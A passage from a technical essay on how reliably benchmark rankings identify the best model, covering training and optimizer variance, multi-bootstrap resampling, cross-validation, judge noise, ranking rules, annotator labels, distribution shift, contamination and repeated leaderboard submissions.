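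Relative to test-set noise, optimizer noise matters more for the gap between two systems than for a single system's score, because pairing by sentence reduces only the test-set noise in the gap. For the Chinese–English systems, the gap would have a standard error of about 2.2 points if the test errors were independent. The p-value for the median runs implies a standard error of about 1.0 point, because both systems translated the same sentences. The optimizer adds a standard deviation of about 0.6 points to the gap. Optimizer noise is therefore more than half as large as test-set noise for the gap, compared with less than a third for a single system.

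Clark and colleagues recommended at least three optimizer runs per system, and more for subtle effects. Three is too few for a gap as small as the German–English one. Even when they drew five runs of each system at random, 250 times over, the middle 95% of the p-values ranged from 0.001 to 0.38.

### Which parts of training matter

The optimizer is only one source of training variance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared several sources on two image tasks, two text tasks and one task that predicts whether protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. For tuning, they ran each of three search methods 20 times on every task, trying up to 200 settings per search.

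Resampling the data caused the most variance. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. Tuning contributed about as much on average as the starting weights.

When Bouthillier and colleagues resampled the data, both the training and the test cases changed. On the three classification tasks they checked, the limited size of the test set explained the resulting variation well, and a frozen-model bootstrap already covers variation from that source. But these variances are for single models. When two models are compared on the same test cases, pairing would reduce the test-set part of the variance in their gap more than the training part, as in the translation experiments. The networks were also small by current standards, so the proportions may differ for newer models.

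They also studied what repeated training is worth if a researcher tunes the model only once. A full repetition would include new tuning. The next table shows how many full repetitions were as informative as a large number of cheaper ones:

| What changes between the cheaper runs | Equivalent number of full repetitions |
|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 2 at best |
| Data split only | 2 to 10 |
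| Everything except tuning | 2 to 100 |

Runs that share something tend to err in the same direction. If v is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

v/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρv

With ρ = 0.5, the average of a hundred runs has a variance of 0.505v, about the same as the average of two independent runs. This is the same design effect as before, with training runs instead of questions about one passage. The correlation between runs also explains the surprising advice to randomize as much as possible. Changing both the data split and the starting weights makes individual scores vary more, but it makes their average more accurate because the scores are less correlated.

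Reusing one set of tuned settings can save a lot of time. A hundred repetitions took 21 hours this way, compared with 1,070 hours when the settings were tuned again for each repetition.

Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated decisions about which of two algorithms is better. One common rule was to train each algorithm once and accept a gap at least as large as a typical published improvement, about two standard deviations of a single score. This rule led to false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Their own method trains both algorithms on many splits and counts how often one beats the other. It led to false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

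That count is a rank-1 share for two procedures, with new training in every repetition. They call A better if the confidence interval for its share lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. The second condition is weak because it requires only that the data don't rule out a share above 75%, so A's true share could still be 60%.

A similar measure appears in research on optimization algorithms, which search for the lowest value of a function and often use random numbers. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define one algorithm's superiority over another on a given problem as the probability that it finds a lower value when both run with independent seeds, counting ties as one half. The problem stays fixed while the runs vary, the reverse of a frozen-model bootstrap.

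### Resampling training runs and test units together

A researcher who has several trained models per procedure can include both kinds of variation in one bootstrap. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) call their version the multi-bootstrap in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training text, and released all 25 models.

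To compare two procedures with k trained models each on n test units:

1. Draw k of the first procedure's models at random with replacement.
2. Draw k of the second procedure's models in the same way. If each of its models grew out of one of the first procedure's models, use the matching ones instead.
3. Draw n test units with replacement.
4. Score all the drawn models on the drawn units, and average the scores within each procedure.
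5. Record the difference between the averages, and repeat from step 1.

With more than two procedures, ranking the averages in step 4 gives rank-1 shares that include training variance.

Sellam and colleagues used the method to compare two ways to reduce gender bias in BERT. Both trained it on text with gendered pronouns swapped at random, to weaken associations such as "doctor" with "he". One added 50,000 training steps to each existing model, which needs less computation, and the other trained 25 new models from scratch. The bias score was the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a model's tendency to assume a gender and the actual proportions of men and women in the job. A lower score is better. The average was 0.256 with the added steps and 0.192 with training from scratch.

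Their p-value is the fraction of resamples in which the difference has the opposite sign, so subtracting it from one gives a rank-1 share:

| What each resample draws | p-value | Share for training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations only | 0.053 | 95% |
| Trained models only | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| Both | 0.132 | 87% |

The first row uses a frozen-model bootstrap on averages over 25 models. The rank-1 share drops from 95% to 87% when the bootstrap also resamples the models, about the same drop as in the assumed example with the forest.

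The second row implies a training standard error of about 0.027 with 25 models per procedure. With one model per procedure, the error would be five times as large, and the share would be about 67% at best. Among the 25 original models, before the extra training, the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with only one of these models could have reported almost no bias or a great deal.

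Training variance also depends on the metric. The same 25 models hardly differed in accuracy (62.6%, with a spread of 1.2 points). The forest's concordance could therefore be stable over several runs while its Brier score varied.

The theory behind the multi-bootstrap assumes many training runs as well as many test units, but researchers seldom have many runs. With three runs, one resample in nine draws the same run three times. The bootstrap underestimates the training standard error by about 18% with three runs and about 11% with five. A few runs are enough only when the effect is very large.

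In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) report an effect of that size. They took a model that controls a robot arm and trained it further on demonstrations of single tasks, in seven ways, with three training runs for each set of demonstrations. On one task, the model's success rate stayed at 100% for the benchmark's standard starting positions but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% when the object was elsewhere. Success at the other positions fell in all 21 combinations of task and training method. For most of their confidence intervals, they resample what they consider the main source of variation in each experiment. Three runs would be a poor basis for judging a gap of one or two percentage points, but a drop of almost 60 is unlikely to come from one unlucky run.

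### Why cross-validation doesn't settle it

Cross-validation repeats training without extra data. In its ten-fold form, a researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. This gives ten performance gaps between two algorithms, but they are not independent repetitions.

The ten training sets aren't independent, because any two share 80% of the data. Dietterich gives an example in which even separate training sets produce related results. Suppose the data contain a small cluster of cases from one class, and a researcher splits the data in half, training on each half and testing on the other. If the whole cluster lands in one half, a method that classifies each case by its nearest neighbor does badly both times. When it trains on the half without the cluster, it has no examples of the cluster to learn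 from, and when it trains on the other half, the cluster causes it to misclassify nearby cases. If the cluster splits evenly, both results are better.

He found that an ordinary t-test on the ten gaps gives somewhat too many false alarms. His alternative for two algorithms is the 5×2 test:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Train both algorithms on each half and test them on the other, which gives two gaps.
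3. Add up the squared distances of the two gaps from their average.
4. Repeat the first three steps with four more random splits.
5. Average the five sums from step 3, take the square root, and divide the very first gap by it.

To be significant at the 5% level, the result has to be above 2.57 or below −2.57. Dietterich recommends this test for algorithms that are practical to run ten times, and reports that it detects real differences slightly more often than McNemar's test. One weakness is that the algorithms train on only half the data. Another is that the numerator uses only one of the ten gaps, so the conclusion can depend on which split came first.

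Newer theory gives valid confidence intervals for cross-validation, but only under a stability condition. A model is stable if replacing one training case hardly changes its predictions. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey) proves that two models can each be stable while the comparison between them is not. Its examples are the Lasso, a form of linear regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero, and the closely related soft-thresholding. For these methods, the usual cross-validation tests and intervals are invalid even in very favorable conditions.

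The comparison has to be stable relative to its own variation. When two models make nearly the same predictions, the differences between their errors are tiny and vary little. A change that is negligible for either model can then be large relative to that variation. This problem is most likely when the models are very similar, which is also when a reliable comparison matters most for a leaderboard. Bayle and colleagues advise researchers to check relative stability before using cross-validation to compare models.

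### What retraining costs

The remedies differ in what they repeat. For the dropout benchmark, 20 repetitions would require roughly this many training runs:

| Remedy | What is new in each repetition | Training runs per model | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Random numbers used in training | 20 | Training data and tuned settings |
| New training samples | Seeds and training enrollments | 20 | Tuned settings |
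| New tuning | Seeds, training enrollments and tuned settings | 480 | The list of candidate settings |

Runs with new random seeds are the easiest to add, and they are worth having for DeepSurv and Neural-MTLR. A method without internal randomness, such as the ordinary Cox model, would give the same results with every seed. The Cox model still has training variance, because training it on different students would change its coefficients.

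The natural way to vary the training data is to bootstrap it, drawing 22,815 training enrollments with replacement and refitting the model. But each sample contains only about 63% of the original enrollments, or about 14,400, and many of them appear more than once. Training on fewer distinct enrollments may hurt some methods more than others and so change the gap that the researcher wants to measure.

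Duplicates cause a bigger problem during tuning. For the forest, da Silva and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the original training data to choose among the 24 candidates. If the researcher did the same with a bootstrap sample, about 55% of the rows in that fifth would have an identical copy in the data used for fitting. Candidates that memorize their training cases would look better than they are, and the tuning would favor them. The researcher can avoid this by setting aside the validation enrollments before resampling, or by keeping all copies of an enrollment on the same side of the split.

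Testing needs the same care. Bouthillier and colleagues bootstrapped their training sets and tested on the cases left out of each one. Doing this with all 32,593 enrollments in the dropout data would leave about 12,000 for testing each time.

Another option is to draw training samples without replacement. Five non-overlapping samples of 4,563 enrollments would contain no duplicates, so the five runs would give a fairly clean measure of training variance. But each model would be trained on only a fifth of the data, so this variance would probably be larger than for the full models. The ranking could also change, since neural networks and forests may benefit differently from more data.

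Repeated tuning is the most complete remedy, but it takes the most computation. A reasonable compromise for the dropout benchmark would be to retune the forest and the models that score closest to it in a few repetitions, and to refit them with new seeds and training samples in the rest. Training on 22,815 rows takes little computation by current standards, so computing time is a weak reason not to do this.

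### Models that nobody can retrain

Skipping retraining because of the expense is easier to justify for language models. Each of the 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained took about four and a half days on 16 specialized chips, and current models are far larger. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model even if they have the money.

Model comparisons often don't require retraining, because someone choosing between two models available today is comparing fixed models. Retraining matters when the claim is about a method, such as a new way of training models to reason.

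What outsiders can repeat is the generation of answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving half of the questions in a 500-question test and a 50% chance of solving the other half. Its expected score is 70%, and the standard error depends on the number of answers per question:

| Answers per question | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0.9 points |

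Sampling ten answers per question, while keeping the question as the unit of analysis, nearly halves the error. The remaining 0.9 points come from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions can reduce them.

Randomness in generation affects each question separately, so it adds to the scatter between the rows of the score matrix, and an ordinary bootstrap of one answer per question already includes it. Randomness in training affects every answer the model gives. Even a thousand answers per question would therefore measure only this particular model, though very precisely, and would not show what another training run would have produced.

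Judging can be random too. When no simple rule can mark the answers, researchers often have a language model grade them, and it may give the same answer different grades. Averaging several grades reduces this noise. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) avoid it by using the judge's probabilities. Their judge checks solutions to mathematics problems and answers yes or no. They take the probabilities it assigns to the two words and compute the share that belongs to "yes". This equals the share of "yes" verdicts they would get if they ran the same prompt an unlimited number of times. The method works only if the researcher can see the probabilities.

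Neither method corrects for a judge that is consistently wrong. Gulati and Wunder cite earlier findings that such judges can favor longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing. If a judge scores model A higher for its style, it will do so in every repetition, and A's rank-1 share will rise as random noise falls. A researcher needs another judge or human graders to detect this bias.

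Training variance can also enter through the evaluation method. Gulati and Wunder compared the judge's yes-or-no score with a probe, a small model that they trained to predict errors from the judge's internal activity. When a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, the probe caught more of the errors in all six of their settings, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The judge's score needs no fitting, but the probe depends on which labeled answers it was trained on. A bootstrap that redraws only the test answers would therefore leave out the probe's training variance. With another training sample, a lead of 1.3 points might disappear, but a lead of 22.5 points probably would not. Refitting a small probe takes little compute, even when retraining the judge is impossible.

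As an intermediate option, developers can repeat only the last stage of training. Ide and colleagues did this with the robot model, starting every run from the same published model. Such runs support the claim that a method works from that starting point, but they leave out variation from the earlier stages, which can be large. In the BERT experiments, Sellam and colleagues also trained a small classifier five times on top of each language model. Much of the variation in the bias score came from the language model, so training the classifier even a hundred times on one copy of BERT would not have shown it.

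## What else the resampling holds fixed

Retraining the models would add one source of variation that a frozen-model bootstrap leaves out. Even then, every resample would use the same list of models, the same metric, the same labels, and test units from the same source. A model can rank first in nearly every resample and still lose first place when one of these changes.

### The list of models

Suppose a leader has a rank-1 share of 90%, and someone adds a near-copy of it, such as the same model with a slightly different setting. The two get almost the same score in every resample. If each is ahead of the other about half the time, they end up with shares of about 45% each, although no model has become worse. A copy that never beats the original would leave the original's share at 90%.

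The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified are also related, because they use the same language model. They ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, so that language model came first in at least 59.5%, which is the more useful figure for someone choosing a language model. Researchers can detect when related models split first places by adding up those models' shares, and by leaving out each model in turn and recalculating the shares.

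Omitting a strong rival has the opposite effect. Da Silva and colleagues bootstrapped only four of their nine early-window models. They left out Gradient-Boosted Cox, which had a concordance of 0.6621, just above the 0.6619 of DeepSurv, the runner-up among the four. On the integrated Brier score, Gradient-Boosted Cox (0.1148) and a neural network called DeepHit (0.1151) were both close to DeepSurv (0.1145). The next table adds both models to the earlier reconstruction with independent errors, assuming that they have the same standard errors as DeepSurv:

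| Metric | Forest's share among the four models | Forest's share with the two extra models |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 92% | 87% |
| Integrated Brier score | 64% | 58% |

The forest still leads, but less securely, and joint draws would probably make the drops smaller.

### The metric and the ranking rule

The forest's shares of 90% and 64% come from the same predictions for the same students, so only the metric differs. The leader changes on a third metric, calibration, which measures how closely predicted risks match actual dropout rates. Calibration matters if, for example, a university contacts every student with a predicted risk above 30%. The forest had the smallest average gap at week 10, at 1.2 percentage points, but DeepSurv was slightly better at week 20 (1.5 against 1.6) and the Cox model at week 30 (1.1 against 1.4). Da Silva and colleagues did not bootstrap these gaps, so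 the differences may be noise. Calculating shares for every metric that affects the decision would show how far a model's lead depends on the choice of metric.

The rule that turns scores into ranks can matter just as much. Suppose model A scores 0.02 higher than model B on 70 of 100 cases and 0.10 lower on the other 30:

| Rule | Leader | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores, then rank the averages | B | 99.8% |
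| Rank the models on each case, then average the ranks | A | over 99.9% |

Each leader looks almost certain to rank first under its own rule, because every resample applies the same rule as the original ranking. The first rule suits a user who needs to avoid large failures, and the second suits one who only cares which model wins more often.

Wiesenfarth and colleagues describe a third rule, which tests every pair of algorithms and ranks each algorithm by its number of significant wins. They compared rules on a medical-imaging task with 19 algorithms and only ten cases, and the order depended heavily on the rule. Under the test-based rule, all 19 algorithms tied for first in at least 13 of 1,000 resamples because the tests found no significant differences. To check for this dependence, they plot each algorithm's rank under every rule as a line, and the lines cross if the order changes with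 the rule.

Average ranks have another weakness, which is that a third model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on 60 of 100 cases, and a new model C then joins:

| Number of cases | Order without C | Order with C |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 40 | B, A | B, C, A |

Without C, A has an average rank of 1.4 and a rank-1 share of 98%. Adding C doesn't change A's or B's results, but it worsens A's average rank to 1.8. B's average rank stays at 1.6, so B now leads, with a rank-1 share of 91%.

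Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found real cases of this in MMLU results. They ranked 15 language models on high-school world history by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had beaten. The top two models kept their places. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

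A majority vote among the metrics avoids this problem, because the other models don't affect how any two compare. But it can produce a cycle with no leader. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. Where the vote produced no cycle, Gordienko and colleagues resampled the questions, and the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of resamples on average. That figure holds for those three metrics with equal votes.

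When a leaderboard combines several benchmarks, its ranking also depends on how they are weighted. *BenchScope* (2026) analyzes a ranking based on six language-model benchmarks, two of which, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro moved the leader to fourth place, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. When the weights varied at random over all possible combinations, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 models reached first place. Even with weights closer to equal, the leader changed in 19% of trials. Bootstrapping the questions would not show this sensitivity because it keeps the weights constant, but dropping each benchmark in turn and varying the weights would.

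### The labels

If two of three doctors see a collapsed lung in an X-ray, a majority vote labels the image positive, and the image keeps that label in every ordinary resample. Redrawing the three opinions with replacement would change the majority to negative about 26% of the time.

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, used this kind of resampling on skin photographs and chest X-rays. They redrew the annotators' labels for every image 1,000 times, each time scoring and ranking four image-recognition models again and measuring how closely the new ranking matched the original. The images and the trained models stayed the same. They compared ordinary metrics, which need a yes-or-no label, with "soft" versions that use the average of the annotators' ratings.

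They tested the difference in stability on nine tasks. The soft version gave significantly more stable rankings on eight of them under average precision, which rewards a model for placing positive cases near the top of its list. It did so on three under AUROC, the probability that a positive case gets a higher score than a negative one. The tests treat the 1,000 repetitions as the sample, so running more repetitions could make even a trivial difference significant. The results are also correlations between whole rankings, which don't measure how often the leader stayed first.

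Soft labels can also change which system leads. Lionetti and colleagues rescored ten systems from a public chest X-ray leaderboard. For detecting an enlarged heart, the system with the best ordinary AUROC fell to sixth on soft AUROC, and the fourth-place system moved to first. These two systems were nearly tied, only 0.004 apart under either metric.

The direct check is to redraw annotators as well as test units in each resample. This requires the individual annotations, which Lionetti and colleagues urge benchmark makers to publish. The check misses uncertainty in unanimous labels, because redrawing annotators never changes such a label, even if only three people gave it.

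The labels in the dropout benchmark come from administrative records, but researchers still choose how to define the outcome. Da Silva and colleagues count only withdrawals with a recorded date, which make up 22.7% of enrollments. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) uses the same 32,593 enrollments but predicts failure as well as withdrawal, which together make up 52.8%. It trains separate models for the end of each of the first eight weeks. A random forest did best at the earliest cutoffs, and gradient boosting, which also combines decision trees, did best after that.

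This doesn't contradict the dropout benchmark, since the two studies use different models and metrics. But the forest's 90% share applies only to one outcome definition and to predictions made after four weeks. Repeating the ranking for every definition and prediction date that a university might use would show whether the forest still leads.

### New populations

Ordinary resamples have roughly the same mix of units as the test set. Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, changed the mix on purpose. They took 125 models for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, sorted its questions by various features, and cut each sorted list into ten test sets. They then checked whether each set ranked the models differently from random subsets of the same size:

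| Feature used for sorting | Test sets with a significantly different ranking |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among annotators | 9 of 10 |
| Difficulty | 7 of 10 |
| Length | 2 of 10 |

These sets are more extreme than most real changes in population would produce. Still, two of the best models had the same overall score, though the first did better on easy questions and the second on hard ones. A user with mostly hard questions has reason to prefer the second.

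For the dropout models, the most important change would be a new course. The forest's rank-1 share is no evidence of how it would rank on one, because the training and test data both cover the same 22 course runs. *Delving Deeper into MOOC Student Dropout Prediction* (Whitehill, 2017) found that training and testing on the same online course can overstate accuracy by several percentage points.

Some models can lose more accuracy than others on a new course. Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces*, predicted which students would fail or barely pass three computer science courses at two German universities. They trained models on a logic course with 104 students. On that course, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, depending on the week, while elastic net, a regression method that penalizes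 large coefficients, had 0.73 to 0.81. A bootstrap of those students would have ranked the forest above elastic net almost every time. On the other two courses, the forest lost its advantage and elastic net was the most stable. At the second university, where 14% of students were at risk instead of 56%, predictions were generally close to random.

Overfitting probably explains part of this reversal, since an AUROC of 1.00 suggests that the forest had memorized its training students. Testing on new students from the same course would show how much of the loss in performance comes from switching courses.

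As before, the check is to leave whole courses or year groups out of training. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) holds out each of 15 entry cohorts of engineering students in turn. However, it trains on all the other cohorts, so a model tested on an early cohort has learned from later students. A university could never do this, so training only on earlier cohorts would be more realistic.

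### Contamination and repeated submissions

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. Suppose models A and B would each answer 70% of new questions correctly, but A has memorized the answers to 100 of the test's 1,000 questions. A then scores 73% and B scores 70%. If the models disagree on 20% of the questions, A's lead has a standard error of 1.4 points and its rank-1 share is about 98%. Each resample contains about the same proportion of memorized questions, so bootstrapping can't show whether A's lead comes from memorization or ability.

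OpenAI's audit found signs that models had seen SWE-bench Verified questions during training. Researchers can check for this by comparing the models on questions written after training ended. If a model leads only on older questions, having seen them in training may explain the lead.

Dropout models can have a related problem, called leakage, when their inputs include information from after the prediction date. For example, a researcher might add up a student's clicks over the whole course before selecting the data for day 14. Lê and colleagues found that leakage, especially from assessments, can inflate early scores. If leakage helps one model more than another, every resample of the stored predictions includes that advantage. Lê and colleagues check for leakage by recording the date of the latest information behind each input and stopping the run if that date is later than the cutoff.

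Repeated submissions can make a team look better without any contamination. Suppose a team submits ten equally good models to one test and publishes only the best, while a rival submits one model that is just as good. The team scores higher than the rival 91% of the time, and its average lead corresponds to a rank-1 share of about 86%. With 100 submissions, these figures are 99% and 96%. The bootstrap includes only the team's published model, so it can't account for the discarded ones.

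The scores also help the team improve its next submission, even if its models know nothing:

1. Submit 100 sets of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions.
2. Reverse all the answers in any set that scores below 50%.
3. For each question, submit the most common answer across the 100 sets.

The final submission gets about 60% of the questions right because the submitter learned a little about the answers from each score, but it would get 50% on new questions. Its rank-1 share against a rival that guesses once is practically 100%.

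Organizers can expose both problems by publishing the number of attempts and scoring the final models once on a private test set. For public data like the Open University's, which da Silva and colleagues call the most reused in their field, even a new random split isn't entirely fresh, because earlier papers have already shown which inputs and methods work on those students. A cleaner test would need students from later years.

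### Whether one diagnostic could cover everything

The rank-1 share doesn't cover every source of doubt, but neither does any other single diagnostic. Combining all the choices in one bootstrap wouldn't solve the problem. New students or annotators could be drawn from a population, but there is no natural population of metrics or lists of models. Nobody can say how often a resample should include a near-copy of the leader, for example, so the combined share would depend on arbitrary frequencies. Checking each choice separately also shows which one changes the leader.

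Da Silva and colleagues similarly report other metrics alongside the bootstrap and call for local testing before anyone uses the models on new courses. They recommend the forest because it leads on several metrics, which is reasonable for new enrollments in the same courses. But the metrics are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same test enrollments and the integrated Brier score is an average of weekly Brier scores.

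The reply is a weaker excuse for leaving out checks that take little work. Da Silva and colleagues could add the five missing models to the bootstrap and resample the calibration gaps without retraining any models. Ranking the models on new course runs would take more work because it requires retraining.
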